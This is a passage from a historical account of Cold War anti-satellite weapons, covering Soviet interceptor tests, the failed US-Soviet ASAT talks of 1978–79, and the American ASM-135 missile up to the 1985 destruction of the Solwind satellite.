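After December 1971 the Soviet Union attempted no interceptions for more than four years. According to *ASAT*, the government ordered the military to stop because it had signed the SALT agreements in May 1972. RussianSpaceWeb also links the pause to the ABM Treaty. Neither agreement banned such tests, so the pause would have been restraint beyond what the law required.

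However, the Soviet Union launched another target, Kosmos 521, in September 1972, four months after the signing. *ASAT* says that the interceptor's flight was cancelled because of a fault in the target's telemetry. If the military was still preparing a test that autumn, either the order came later than May or it allowed exceptions.

The Soviet Union may have stopped testing for the sake of better relations, but it also had little need for tests at that point. The flight of December 1971 had completed the official trials, and engineers could use the pause to design improvements. The Soviet Union kept the weapon, which became operational in February 1973 according to RussianSpaceWeb and in 1971 according to the CIA. During the pause, American observers saw ground exercises with interceptors on their rockets.

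Official Russian sources explain the resumption of testing as a response to the American Space Shuttle, which the Soviet military thought could carry weapons. *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* suggests other motives, such as gaining leverage in the arms talks and having a weapon ready if they failed. The United States had also just retired its own interceptors. A few Western commentators thought the weapon was really meant for Chinese satellites, because their orbits were tilted at a similar angle to those in the tests. The chapter rejects this view because the tests began before China had a satellite, and because the Soviet Union launched the targets from Plesetsk, in the north, and the interceptors from Baikonur, and only a few orbital angles were in use at both sites.

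The tests suggest that engineering was at least part of the reason. Besides the new sensor, they introduced a much faster attack. On 13 April 1976 Kosmos 814 took off within four minutes of its target passing over the launch site. It entered a lower, faster orbit between 116 and 479 km, caught up with the target, then fired its engine and "popped up" past it 42 minutes after launch. RussianSpaceWeb says that upgrades between 1973 and 1978 doubled the range of altitudes the weapon could attack, and the military formally accepted the improved version in November 1978. The tests also helped revive the American anti-satellite program.

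The Soviet Union paused testing again between May 1978 and April 1980, a period that included its anti-satellite talks with the United States. It resumed testing after its invasion of Afghanistan had ended the talks. It had twice suspended tests around the time of an agreement or negotiation with the United States, and it kept the weapon both times.

### The exercise of June 1982

The last test was part of a rehearsal for nuclear war. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that on 18 June 1982, the Soviet Union launched Kosmos 1379 during an exercise that also included launches of two intercontinental missiles, a medium-range missile and a submarine-launched missile. The Soviet Union fired two more long-range missiles as targets and shot them down with defensive interceptors. Kosmos 1379 passed its target at an altitude of roughly 1,000 km at about 14:23 GMT, a little over three hours after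 launch.

During those three hours the Soviet Union also launched a navigation satellite from Plesetsk and a photographic satellite from Baikonur. It had never launched other spacecraft during an anti-satellite test. The magazine suggested that the two launches might have represented replacements for satellites that the United States had destroyed in the imagined war. This is plausible, because the Soviet Union made 101 launches that year, or one every three and a half days on average, so two were unlikely to fall within the same three hours by chance. The rocket carrying the navigation satellite shut down early, and the satellite burned up nine days later.

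The magazine also suggested that the exercise was a signal to Washington. It took place just after the opening of UN disarmament talks and nine days before the first Space Shuttle flight for the US Defense Department. The timing is the only evidence that it was a signal, and an exercise of this size must have taken a long time to plan.

*The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* says that the interceptor reached its target but the fuse fired too late. Even so, the exercise is good evidence that the Soviet military was preparing to attack satellites as part of a nuclear war and to lose some of its own. This fits the CIA's judgment that Soviet attacks on American satellites were likely only in a war.

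### How much the weapon could have done

The launch site imposed the twice-daily wait for a target and also put some satellites out of reach. Baikonur is about 46 degrees north, and a spacecraft cannot launch directly into an orbit tilted less than the latitude of its launch site. Most crewed American spacecraft flew in such orbits.

The faster, one-orbit attack could cut the defender's warning from about three hours to 42 minutes. Having both methods also made it harder for the defender to decide when to release decoys, because a satellite that released them in time for a one-orbit attack might have none left if the interceptor arrived an orbit later. But warning of any length was of little use to American satellites that had hardly any protection.

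The number of launches was another limit. Each interceptor could attack only one satellite, and there were two launchpads. The CIA estimated that a crew could move an interceptor to the pad in an hour and launch it one to two hours later. The same estimate, which the National Archives has released, gives a usual maximum of six to eight launches on the first day, a capacity shared with ocean-surveillance satellites. If every launch had carried an interceptor, and they had succeeded as often as the radar-guided version had in the CIA's count, they would have destroyed four or five satellites. This calculation leaves out the wait for each target to come into position. Four or five satellites would have been a small part of the American fleet but a large part of its few photographic satellites.

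Sources disagree most about the weapon's maximum altitude. The CIA said the tests had demonstrated interceptions up to 1,600 km. Mowthorpe, in *The Russian space threat and a defense against it with guardian satellites*, gives 2,200 km, and *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* gives about 5,000 km. The higher figures must be estimates of what the interceptor could have done, because no test went that high. Even the CIA's figure is probably based on the flight of Kosmos 918 in June 1977. Western analysts thought it had reached its target at 1,575 km, but *ASAT* counts it as a failure. Secure World Foundation puts the actual interceptions between 230 and 1,000 km.

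None of these figures comes close to geostationary orbit, at about 36,000 km. The CIA also ruled out satellites on long elliptical orbits as targets, because they passed too quickly through the heights the interceptor could reach. In 1985 it saw no sign of a version for higher orbits, although RussianSpaceWeb says the Soviet Union began developing one in 1988. These limits make it hard to accept, at least for the IS, Stein's view that the Soviet weapons were meant to threaten American early-warning satellites. The IS could not reach those satellites, so restraint is not needed to explain why the Soviet Union did not attack them with it. The photographic satellites were well within its range, so their survival needs another explanation.

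In 1983 the CIA wrote that Soviet anti-satellite capabilities fell short of what the Soviet military apparently wanted for a war. In 1985 it called the co-orbital interceptor a "significant threat" to American satellites in low orbit but thought its effectiveness was limited.

### The Almaz gun and Naryad

The Soviet Union also worried about attacks on its own spacecraft. It armed a military space station, Almaz, with a 23 mm cannon adapted from an aircraft gun. According to The Space Review's *Self-defense in space*, the cannon could fire 950 rounds a minute and hit targets up to 3 km away. It was fixed, so the crew had to turn the whole station to aim it.

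The station that carried the complete weapon flew in 1974 as Salyut 3, a name that made it look like one of the civilian Salyut stations. Its two cosmonauts practised aiming by sighting stars through a periscope, but did not fire the cannon because nobody knew how the recoil would affect the station. The cannon fired successfully in January 1975, after they had left and shortly before the station came down. Engineers also developed a missile with a range of about 100 km for a later station, but it never flew.

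The Space Review suggests that Soviet planners either greatly overestimated American anti-satellite weapons or had poor intelligence about them. The United States was about to retire its last interceptors when the cannon fired. The next Almaz station, launched in 1976, carried no defensive equipment, partly to save weight and perhaps because the United States had retired its interceptors.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union began work on Naryad ("guard"), a more ambitious successor to the IS. A silo-launched missile would carry it into space, and it had enough fuel to change its orbit substantially. Stein describes it as able to approach a satellite or fire small missiles at it, whereas the IS could attack only by blowing itself up. Naryad was also designed for many launches in quick succession, which would have removed one of the IS's main limits.

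Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev saw the IS and a Naryad prototype at Baikonur in May 1987. General Anatoly Zavalishin, who showed him around, urged him to end the halt in testing that began in 1983 and promised to disguise the new tests. Zavalishin recalls in memoirs quoted by RussianSpaceWeb that Gorbachev gave a rambling answer that ended in a "polite, but resolute refusal". The Soviet Union had a working interceptor at the time, so the lack of tests was a political decision.

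Development continued despite the refusal. An improved IS that could attack within its first orbit entered service in April 1991. According to Secure World Foundation, the rocket for Naryad made two test flights in 1990 and 1991 without reaching orbit. In December 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, the same type of rocket put an amateur-radio satellite into orbit. Something from the launch broke into 27 trackable pieces soon afterwards, which led to rumours that the rocket had also carried a Naryad interceptor.

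## The anti-satellite talks of 1978–79

When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, the Soviet Union was testing its interceptor again and the United States had retired its own. In March he told reporters he had suggested to Moscow that neither country arm satellites or destroy observation satellites. The same month, the Defense Department announced that it was speeding up military space programs. *ASAT Arms Control* describes this as a "two-track" policy of negotiating while developing a weapon. In Moscow at the end of March, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance proposed talks, and the Soviet government reportedly agreed in principle. The talks opened 14 months later, in June 1978.

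### Fourteen months of preparation

The United States caused most of the delay. According to *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, Soviet officials asked at least once when the United States would have a position. Carter had ordered a review of all American space activities on 28 March 1977. In the National Security Council's *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC 23* (1977), known as PRM-23, he said he was concerned that the country had no "coherent national space policy", and he put the secretary of defense, Harold Brown, in charge of the review.

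The Defense Department wanted to finish the space review before talking to the Soviets, and it did not want an agreement to stop its planned tests. The State Department wanted to start sooner but agreed that talks should not slow the American weapon. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which ran many of the country's arms negotiations, wanted to ban tests, but the Defense Department and others defeated that proposal. Leitenberg thought the Defense Department contradicted itself by worrying that the United States could not verify a ban on deploying these weapons while wanting both sides to continue the development that would make verification harder.

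Some of this resistance predated Carter. In a 1976 report to the National Security Council, the White House panel had advised the United States not to delay its own weapon to wait for arms control. The panel also thought that Soviet leaders would decide whether to attack American satellites based on the military value of an attack, regardless of whether the United States had a similar weapon. If so, building an American interceptor would not deter them.

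Vance had a more immediate reason to want an agreement. He was negotiating SALT II, a new treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and in October 1977 senators questioned him at length about whether satellites could continue to monitor Soviet compliance. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Shulman, 1977) records that Vance then told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that an anti-satellite proposal would come soon and would significantly affect whether the Senate approved SALT.

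The proposal took longer than planned. In December 1977, Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, warned Defense Secretary Harold Brown in *Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Arms Control Negotiations* that the subject had turned out to be much harder than officials expected. He found wide agreement that a ban would be useful, but nobody could easily turn the idea into workable rules. Slocombe, the CIA, NASA and the staff of the Joint Chiefs all wanted more time, particularly because the United States would be negotiating from "a position of relative inferiority".

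Carter also had to decide whether to test the American weapon, a small missile launched from an aircraft, in space. He had at first restricted such tests. In late February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, proposed lifting the restriction before Vance began talking to the Soviets. Brown (1978) agreed in *U.S. Position Regarding ASAT Policy*, arguing that nobody could be confident in the weapon without testing it against targets in space, and that Moscow would be more likely to accept American proposals if the United States firmly intended to build it. He added that the United States could impress the Soviets sooner by assembling an interceptor from available parts and launching it on a Minuteman missile, which would take about 12 months and cost about $50 million. He advised against this because it might take resources from the better, air-launched weapon.

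In *US Position Regarding Anti-Satellite Arms Control*, Vance did not want to give the impression that the United States had already decided to test. He proposed that the Pentagon plan for tests but that Carter decide later whether to hold them, based largely on "whether the Soviets continue to test". This proposal for conditional restraint was similar in principle to the law Congress passed in 1985.

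Carter formally chose Brown's version. But Brzezinski, in *U.S. Position Regarding Anti-Satellites (ASAT)*, had suggested that any limit of the kind Vance wanted should be a private understanding between Carter and Brown, to avoid weakening a "very positive statement on testing". Carter wrote beside this, "ok. Tell Harold." He seems to have wanted Moscow to expect American tests while keeping the option of not holding them. The drawback of keeping the limit private was that Soviet leaders could not respond to it.

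President Carter issued PD-33, *Arms Control for Anti-satellite Systems*, on 10 March 1978. PD-37, the National Security Council's *National Space Policy*, followed on 11 May and set the broader policy that had come out of the review. In the version the White House released in June, the United States sought "verifiable comprehensive limits" on anti-satellite weapons and promised to develop its own weapons "vigorously" if it could not get them.

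### What an agreement could prohibit

One possible agreement would have banned attacks on satellites without restricting anti-satellite weapons. Another would have banned or suspended tests of the weapons and perhaps required the Soviet Union to dismantle its interceptor.

Senior officials discussed both on 15 February 1978. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, they decided that Vance should first propose, informally and without publicity, an agreement to define an attack on the other side's satellite as a hostile act. He would also suggest that both countries stop testing immediately as a sign of good faith. The officials approved a broader set of terms for later:

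| Activity | Draft American terms |
|---|---|
| Testing ASATs in space or against objects in space | Prohibited in peace and war |
| Using ASATs or preparing them for use | Prohibited in peace and war |
| Interfering with the other side's space systems | Prohibited in peace and war, except that electronic interference would be prohibited only in peacetime |
| Testing electronic ASATs, such as jammers, in space and against objects there | Permitted |
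| Research, and tests that did not reach space | Permitted |

Carter drew arrows between the ban on testing ASATs in space and the permission to test electronic ones there, and wrote "seems in conflict". The officials had presumably meant the ban to cover only weapons that did physical damage, but had not said so.

A ban on attacks would have been simpler to negotiate than limits on weapons, but it would have left the weapons in place. Leitenberg argues that once a weapon is ready, leaders will decide on military grounds whether to use it, whatever the law says. In his view, the law influences that decision mainly by restricting preparations beforehand. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, made a similar case for restricting the weapons. He said that nobody could rely on a treaty of that kind in a war, but that it would reduce what a country could secretly prepare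 in peacetime.

### Helsinki, Bern and Vienna

The delegations met in Helsinki from 8 to 16 June 1978. Paul Warnke, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American side, and Ambassador Oleg Khlestov led the Soviet side. Brzezinski had issued the *Instructions to US Delegation to ASAT Talks with the Soviets* (1978) only two days before the talks began. *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* (1978), a Reuter report in The Press, reported Khlestov's view that the talks should not be linked to SALT. Warnke had come from the SALT talks in Geneva and warned that he might not be able to stay.

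Officials called the meeting preliminary, and the delegations talked for about two hours a day. The Soviet side apparently never acknowledged that it was testing an anti-satellite weapon. According to press reports that Leitenberg cites, both sides leaned toward banning the use of these weapons but not their development. Around the same time, an unnamed White House official told reporters that with the programs under way, "we could clean up the sky in 24 hours", although the United States had no working interceptor.

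The second round, in Bern, consisted of 12 sessions from 23 January to 16 February 1979. Brzezinski (1979) set out the American objectives the day before it opened, and the press reported at the time that Carter was still deciding between hard bargaining and a further exchange of information. Robert Buchheim, formerly Warnke's deputy, took over the American team that year. The two sides answered questions left from Helsinki, and the Americans learned what mattered most to the Soviets. About a month later, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* identified two Soviet concerns: whose satellites an agreement would protect, and whether it would protect satellites that the Soviet Union considered hostile or illegal. The American delegation had not given "clear, firm" answers on either. Vance thought it could do so, and that Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev,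 might reach at least an agreement in principle at their summit in June.

The last round opened in Vienna on 23 April 1979 with some reason for optimism. Wilson (1979), in *Soviets Ceased Antisatellite Testing 11 Months Ago*, reported that the Soviet Union had not tested its interceptor since 19 May 1978. American officials said they did not know why. Brown told the newspaper that a one-year freeze might be feasible because neither side had tested in the past year. He said the usual difficulty was that a government might want to slow the competition but fear that its rival would continue.

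On 16 May the delegations exchanged draft texts and began work on a joint one. The next day Vance told Dobrynin the talks were making progress, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. He welcomed the Soviet response to the American proposal for a test suspension and said the sides were getting closer to agreement on which satellites to protect. The hardest remaining issue was probably what the Soviets called "hostile acts".

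The round ended on 15 June without an agreement, and the delegations never met again. On 18 June Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, also in Vienna. Buchheim later told the Senate that the delegations had agreed that whichever side was ready to resume would notify the other through diplomatic channels.

### Defining an attack

The delegations had to define which acts to prohibit. By May 1979 the Americans wanted to ban only damaging a satellite, destroying it, or changing its trajectory. Their draft of February 1978 would also have banned electronic interference in peacetime. Before Bern, the State Department and the arms control agency had reportedly favored an even broader policy of "non-interference", which would have covered jamming, overheating a satellite's sensors with a laser, blocking its view, and sending it false commands to make it destroy itself.

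The Soviet delegation now wanted the longer list of prohibited acts. In a restricted meeting at the Soviet embassy on 4 May, Khlestov said that the agreement should prohibit every act that could stop a satellite from functioning normally, including disabling its equipment without destroying it (*Telegram From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State*, 1979).

Buchheim replied that there were many other ways to make a satellite's mission ineffective, and that the agreement should not cover them. Khlestov asked for examples, and Buchheim told him to ask his own experts. Buchheim was probably thinking of methods such as jamming, hiding and deception, and may not have wanted to discuss American capabilities. Under the American text, a "ban on attacks" would still have let each side try to stop the other's satellites from being useful, as long as it did not touch the satellites themselves.

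### Satellites accused of hostile acts

The Soviet Union wanted an exception to its long list. If a satellite was being used for "hostile" or "pernicious" acts, the country harmed should be free to damage or destroy it. The United States used the term "hostile act" differently in 1978, to mean an attack on a satellite.

Soviet lawyers had in mind at least one kind of satellite that was not a weapon, the direct-broadcast satellite, which could beam foreign television straight into homes. Moscow considered this a violation of its sovereignty. According to Leitenberg, the exception would have covered acts that infringed on national sovereignty or damaged the environment, so its limits would have been very unclear.

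Khlestov's argument for an explicit self-defense exception had some logic. The agreement would have no end date and would prohibit all the most effective ways to stop a satellite. If a satellite then did something dangerous, a country might have minutes or hours to respond, but withdrawing from the agreement would take weeks or months. Both sides accepted that countries had a right to defend themselves, so it made sense to write that right into the agreement. He also thought a clear exception would discourage anyone from using satellites dangerously.

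The Americans said the exception would cancel the rule. General Bradburn, a member of their delegation, said that if each side could take whatever defensive measures it wanted, it would be accepting no limits. Buchheim said he found it hard to take seriously the idea of a satellite that suddenly became a monster and swallowed Cleveland in a few seconds. He argued that nobody could build such a thing in a day, and that the United States would notice and raise the matter before it was finished. He proposed consultations, then amendments if necessary, and withdrawal as a last resort.

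The talk of minutes also made Buchheim suspicious. He asked whether the Soviets had a particular problem in mind. At Helsinki they had said they were worried about third countries, but at Bern the Americans had come to understand that they were worried about the United States. Khlestov insisted that the case was hypothetical and could involve anyone.

The gap was narrower than this exchange suggests. Vance was willing to mention the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, and he told Carter in March that this would not amount to accepting Soviet force against satellites, "except those which present a military threat". He therefore accepted that an agreement would not protect every satellite in all circumstances, and he wanted the United States to have the same right to act against the Soviet interceptor. The two sides disagreed about satellites that were objectionable but not dangerous,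 and about who would decide which satellites were dangerous. Vance told Dobrynin that under the Soviet text, a country could attack a satellite simply by claiming to be the target of a hostile act.

At the 4 May meeting, Buchheim said that his side assumed the Soviet Union would never destroy an American satellite "unless it had serious reasons to do so", and that the same was true of the United States. His statement is unusually direct evidence of the expectation behind tacit restraint. Both delegations thought attacks unlikely, but the Soviet side would not promise to refrain in every case.

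### Satellites of other countries

The Soviet Union did not want any agreement with the United States to extend to the satellites of other NATO members or China. Moscow regarded China as an adversary in its own right. Vance thought the Soviets also feared that the United States might claim protection for a nominally American satellite that actually served China.

He suggested protecting every satellite that either country had launched, as long as that country still shared in its use. This would have covered satellites the United States used jointly with its allies, but not those it had launched and handed over completely. By mid-May the two sides were close to an understanding, so this issue was probably not what prevented an agreement.

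### The existing interceptor and verification

The Soviet Union had tested its weapon many times, while the American missile had never flown. A permanent ban on tests would have frozen that difference. The officials who met in February 1978 therefore asked for a study of whether to accept the Soviet lead or let both sides continue testing until their capabilities were more equal. Before the Bern talks, the Defense Department reportedly favored a two-step treaty that would allow a certain number of tests, so that the United States could catch up, before imposing limits. In April 1979, some specialists at the Pentagon and the CIA still argued that the two sides could not be equal until the United States had tested.

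Carter's reported objectives for Vienna were a ban on tests, the dismantling of the Soviet launchers, and verification measures. The Americans also suggested a short-term ban, to be signed at the summit. Vance said in March that it would last one year, while Leitenberg says it would have run until January 1981.

A short ban would hardly have affected American test plans. Brown had written in 1978 that he wanted to keep open the option of test flights in 1981, and Wilson reported that none was likely before 1980. The Soviet Union would have given up tests it could hold at any time, and the American missile would have been nearly ready when the ban expired. This may explain why Moscow, according to Leitenberg, rejected the proposal even though it was not testing at the time. By staying silent about its pause, it remained free to resume testing whenever it liked. But Vance welcomed the Soviet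 reply in May, which suggests that Moscow did not flatly refuse at first.

Verification was difficult mainly because even a few hidden interceptors could do great damage, a problem Slocombe described as "potentially large payoffs from small violations." Brown told Congress that the United States could not be sure the Soviet Union had not kept or increased its anti-satellite capability.

American intelligence could follow tests in orbit but was less certain how much warning it would have if the Soviet Union prepared to abandon an agreement. In comments on the CIA's *ASAT Arms Control Paper*, officials declined to judge on their own how much the gaps in monitoring would affect American security. They also wanted a longer study of how much warning was possible.

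Officials were still discussing these problems as the talks ended. On 13 June 1979, two days before the last session, a memorandum in the National Reconnaissance Office's *ASAT Treaty* (1979) noted that Vance had written to Carter "strongly" advocating a treaty with a ban on testing. Intelligence officials were drafting a reply about a new collection system, apparently intended to help monitor such a ban, and said the system had neither approval nor funding.

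### The Space Shuttle

The Soviet delegation also wanted an agreement to restrict the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The State Department's *Preface* to its published documents on the talks says that Moscow insisted the Shuttle program "be subject to any ASAT agreement". But Leitenberg says that the Soviets regarded the Shuttle as a potential anti-satellite weapon and wanted the United States either to end the program or to limit the Shuttle's activities, especially its approaches to satellites. The available accounts are summaries by an American historian and an American analyst, not the Soviet text, and they leave unclear whether Moscow seriously expected the United States to cancel the Shuttle, a far larger demand than a limit on approaching other countries' satellites.

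The Soviet concern had some basis, since the Shuttle could pick up a satellite and bring it inside its cargo bay. The Soviet delegation had asked for a ban on "displacing" satellites from their orbits, which would have covered such a seizure. The United States said that it had no plans to use the Shuttle as a weapon, and that risking such an expensive and vulnerable vehicle in this way would be foolish. Leitenberg accepts the argument but notes that the Americans weakened it by disclosing that the Shuttle would carry equipment for tracking Soviet satellites and might inspect Soviet space weapons.

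The concern continued after the talks ended. Moscow proposed a treaty on space weapons in August 1981, four months after the Shuttle's first flight. *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon* (Stearman, 1981) reported that State Department analysts thought the flight might have prompted the proposal.

### Why there was no agreement

The talks had already failed to produce an agreement in time for the summit when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, six months after the last session. The invasion can therefore explain only why the talks did not resume.

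The Russian historians Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, give more weight to what happened in Washington. They argue that disputes between departments made it hard to write instructions for the American delegation, whose task was in effect to obtain Soviet concessions without offering anything equivalent. They attribute the six-month gap to the wait for SALT II to be ratified, and say the invasion of Afghanistan then ended the talks. Their bibliography includes Khlestov's memoirs but consists mostly of American documents and Western studies, so their account is not an independent Soviet record of the decisions in Moscow.

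Their charge of unequal terms fits the short test ban better than it fits a permanent one. Under a permanent ban, the United States would have given up a weapon that both its own officials and outside analysts expected to be better than the Soviet one. In return for that protection, the Soviet Union would have given up a working weapon of limited value. Brown was confident that the United States had the technology to win a race if it spent the money.

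Leitenberg puts more of the blame on Moscow. He thinks the vague exception for hostile acts and the rejection of a test ban showed little desire for a quick agreement. Unnamed American officials later suggested that the Soviets had mainly wanted to improve the chances of SALT II. This is possible, since Vance had told Dobrynin in 1977 that the two subjects were connected, although Khlestov publicly denied a link at Helsinki. The signing of SALT II would have weakened that motive but not removed it, because the Senate still had to approve the treaty.

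The American record supports the view that divided aims did much to hurt the talks. The United States took more than a year to begin talks, wrote its instructions at the last minute, and came to Bern without firm answers to the questions the Soviets cared about most. By the time its position was clearer, the summit was only three months away. Yet documents from May 1979 also show progress on a joint text and on which satellites to protect. The dispute over hostile acts was serious, but both sides already accepted a right of self-defense and might have found wording that left its limits vague, just as the 1972 agreements had been vague about which satellites they protected.

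The Soviet interceptor would have been harder to deal with. A ban on attacks could have left it in place, but many in Washington would not have trusted such an agreement. Banning the weapons themselves would have required the Soviet Union to give up its interceptor, and the United States would have had no reliable way to check that it had. With more time, the two sides might therefore have promised not to attack satellites or temporarily halted testing, but they were much less likely to agree to eliminate the weapons.

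## The American air-launched missile, 1977–1988

President Gerald Ford ordered the development of an anti-satellite weapon on 18 January 1977, two days before Carter replaced him, and the United States continued developing it during the talks. It became the ASM-135, a missile that an F-15 fighter carried to high altitude and launched into space.

### Ford's directive

Ford explained his reasons in *National Security Decision Memorandum 345*. He was concerned that the Soviet Union was using satellites, such as those for ocean surveillance, to support its forces directly. He decided that Moscow should not have "an exclusive sanctuary in space" for such satellites.

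Ford ordered two kinds of weapon. One was a non-nuclear interceptor that could destroy six to ten important satellites in low orbit within a week. The other would electronically disable satellites at any altitude up to geostationary orbit. Its effects would be reversible, so the United States could use it earlier in a crisis. The government would acknowledge the interceptor but keep the electronic weapon secret, because Ford did not want to provoke similar attacks on the American satellites in high orbits that intercepted radio and radar signals.

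The interceptor had a more modest task than the one the military's air and space defense command had previously requested, which was to destroy 40 satellites within 24 hours, 15 of them in high orbits. Smith, who summarized the White House panel's report in 1976, thought this demand had forced engineers toward very advanced technology and would have made the system slow and expensive to build. He called the smaller program "restrained competition", as opposed to an all-out contest in space. He wrote that no Soviet satellite in a high orbit directly threatened the United States, and that early-warning satellites "would not be attacked indiscriminately in any event". Ford also told the arms control agency to look for ways to restrict interceptors that could reach high orbits.

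The United States exempted only some satellites from attack, depending on what they did. Ford promised to respect the 1972 agreements, but those did not protect satellites that guided weapons. He also wanted to be ready for a conflict in which the Soviet Union abandoned the agreements. In *U.S. Anti-Satellite Capabilities*, Scowcroft (1976) told him that communications satellites in low orbit, and possibly photographic satellites, could become targets too.

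Some intelligence officials feared that an American weapon would encourage the Soviet Union to interfere more with American reconnaissance satellites, even in peacetime. They thought the loss of intelligence might outweigh the weapon's value, and they asked for further study. Their reasoning was close to Eisenhower's, but it did not prevail. Jack Marsh, an adviser who reviewed Scowcroft's proposal for Ford, supported going ahead because he expected Moscow to gain a lead and then try to freeze it.

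The Space Review concludes from documents from 1976 that the aim was to attack Soviet satellites, not to deter attacks on American ones. The panel had called the ability to respond in kind a "fortuitous benefit". Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, gave deterrence much more weight. *A United States Antisatellite Policy for a Multipolar World* (Hunter, 1995) reports that he told Congress in March 1984 that the country needed the weapon to deter Soviet attacks on its satellites in a crisis and to threaten the Soviet satellites that could target American forces. Ford had ordered the weapon several years earlier, mainly for attack, so deterrence was a later justification.

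### The Navy's doubts

At first, the Navy worried less about the ocean-surveillance satellites than the weapon's supporters did. In March 1983 Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Congress that the Soviet Union could use them to target an aircraft carrier fairly easily. Vice Admiral Gordon Nagler disagreed the same day. A year later Admiral Noel Gayler explained that ships could reduce their radio and radar transmissions to avoid detection, and could jam or deceive a radar satellite.

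Vice Admiral Henry Mustin said that his ships hid from Soviet surveillance during a NATO exercise in 1985, disappearing off Halifax, Canada, and reappearing about 650 km west of the Hebrides only when they chose to. His evidence is useful because it comes from ships at sea, but this was a peacetime exercise, when few of the Soviet ocean-surveillance satellites were in orbit. A fleet that keeps its radars and radios quiet also loses some of its ability to see and communicate.

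Hunter suggests that the Navy may have been unenthusiastic because the missile belonged to the Air Force. The Navy's support grew during the mid-1980s. Admiral Carlisle Trost later explained that the Navy had considered the Soviet satellites rudimentary early in the decade and had become more concerned as they improved.

### From the fighter to the target

In 1978 the Defense Department told the Air Force to produce the weapon, and Vought won the contract the next year. The missile was 5.4 metres long and weighed 1,180 kg (Parsch 2002, *Vought ASM-135 ASAT*).

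In an attack, the tracking network first measured the target's orbit. Planners then chose the time and place of the collision and worked backwards to a flight plan for the aircraft. The pilot followed a series of waypoints and had to keep more precisely to schedule as he approached the last one. Ground controllers could radio him corrections. He then accelerated past the speed of sound, pulled the fighter into a climb of 60 to 65 degrees and released the missile at a height of about 11.6 km.

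The missile had two rocket stages, the first from an existing air-to-ground missile and the second from a rocket that launched small satellites. They carried the homing vehicle into space, and the second stage pointed it toward the target.

The homing vehicle was a short cylinder that a Washington Post reporter nicknamed the "flying tomato can". A telescope in the middle detected the satellite's heat against the cold background of space. Liquid helium cooled the sensor to about −268 °C so that its own heat would not hide the target's. The supply of coolant limited how long the pilot could wait before launching. In the test aircraft, a large flask of helium took the place of the back seat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* (2009).

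The vehicle spun to stay stable. Its only engines were 63 or 64 small rocket motors around its side, which could push it sideways into the satellite's path but not drive it forward. The motors could correct only small errors, so the aircraft and the two rocket stages had to deliver it very close to the right place at the right time.

The weapon carried no explosive because an object that strikes at 7 km a second releases more than five times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. A collision at roughly 0.4 km a second, the speed of the first Soviet attempt, would have released only about a fiftieth as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

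### Comparison with the Soviet interceptor

| | American ASM-135 | Soviet IS |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | From an F-15 in flight | From two launchpads at Baikonur |
| Time from launch to target | Minutes | 42 minutes to about three and a half hours |
| Closing speed | About 7 to 11 km a second | About 0.4 km a second in the first attempt |
| Method of destruction | Collision | Explosive charge and fragments |
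| Maximum height | At least 560 km | 1,000 to 1,600 km in tests |
| Attempts against satellites | One, successful | 20, with nine to 15 successes by the main counts |

The American missile was faster and more flexible. An F-15 could fly to a point beneath a satellite's path, refuelling on the way, instead of waiting for that path to cross a fixed launch site. The pilot could also launch at different speeds to suit targets at different heights. The Air Force planned to buy up to 112 missiles, modify 20 fighters, and base one squadron at Langley in Virginia and another at McChord in Washington state.

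The missile's short flight left the target satellite little time to escape. In 1983 the CIA concluded that moving the satellite was the Soviet Union's only direct defense. It described an air strike on the F-15s or their base as a "theoretical option" and expected countermeasures to be of limited use.

The Soviet interceptor could reach higher than the American missile. Most accounts give the American missile a ceiling of about 560 km, though Parsch allows that it might have reached 1,000 km. Even 560 km was high enough to reach the Soviet ocean-surveillance and photographic satellites. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the missile could not attack the Soviet satellites used for early warning, navigation or advanced communications from the planned bases. More bases or a larger rocket would have extended its reach.

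The missile's low ceiling was partly deliberate. The panel of 1976 had recommended a low-altitude weapon mainly because one that could reach every orbit would have cost more and taken years longer, but Ford had also wanted to restrict high-altitude interceptors on both sides. As a result, neither country's interceptor could threaten the other's early-warning satellites.

### The first two launches

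The Air Force first carried the missile on an F-15, without launching it, on 21 December 1982. It planned 12 launches, and the first took place on 21 January 1984. That missile had no homing vehicle and was aimed at an empty point in space. Both rocket stages and the guidance system worked, and the Air Force considered the test a success.

The homing vehicle first flew in November 1984, aimed at a star. Like a satellite, a star gives off heat against a cold background, so the test could show whether the sensor was able to find and follow such a target. The Air Force called the test a partial success.

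The next launch was to be the first against an object in orbit. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, described the preparations in *Status Of The U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1985). In May an independent Air Force group listed 30 technical concerns, 16 about the weapon and 14 about the target vehicle. It rated two of the weapon concerns as high risks and put the chance of meeting all the main objectives at less than 50 percent. Air Force officials promised to resolve the concerns before the test, but said they could do nothing reasonable to improve the odds.

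### The destruction of Solwind

The Air Force chose a working American satellite, Solwind P78-1, as its target. The satellite weighed about a ton and had been studying the Sun since 1979. Reagan approved the test on 20 August 1985. The Air Force scheduled it for 4 September but had to delay it because the law required 15 days' notice to Congress. Opponents, including several members of Congress, went to court to stop the test, but on 12 September Judge Norma Johnson refused to block it.

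Major Wilbert "Doug" Pearson launched the missile off the coast of California the next day. He could not see the collision from his cockpit, so he and a friend in the control room had agreed on a coded exchange about his altitude to tell him whether the missile had hit. In Smithsonian magazine's *The First Space Ace*, Pearson recalls that his friend never needed the code, because Pearson could hear the control room cheering as soon as the radio opened.

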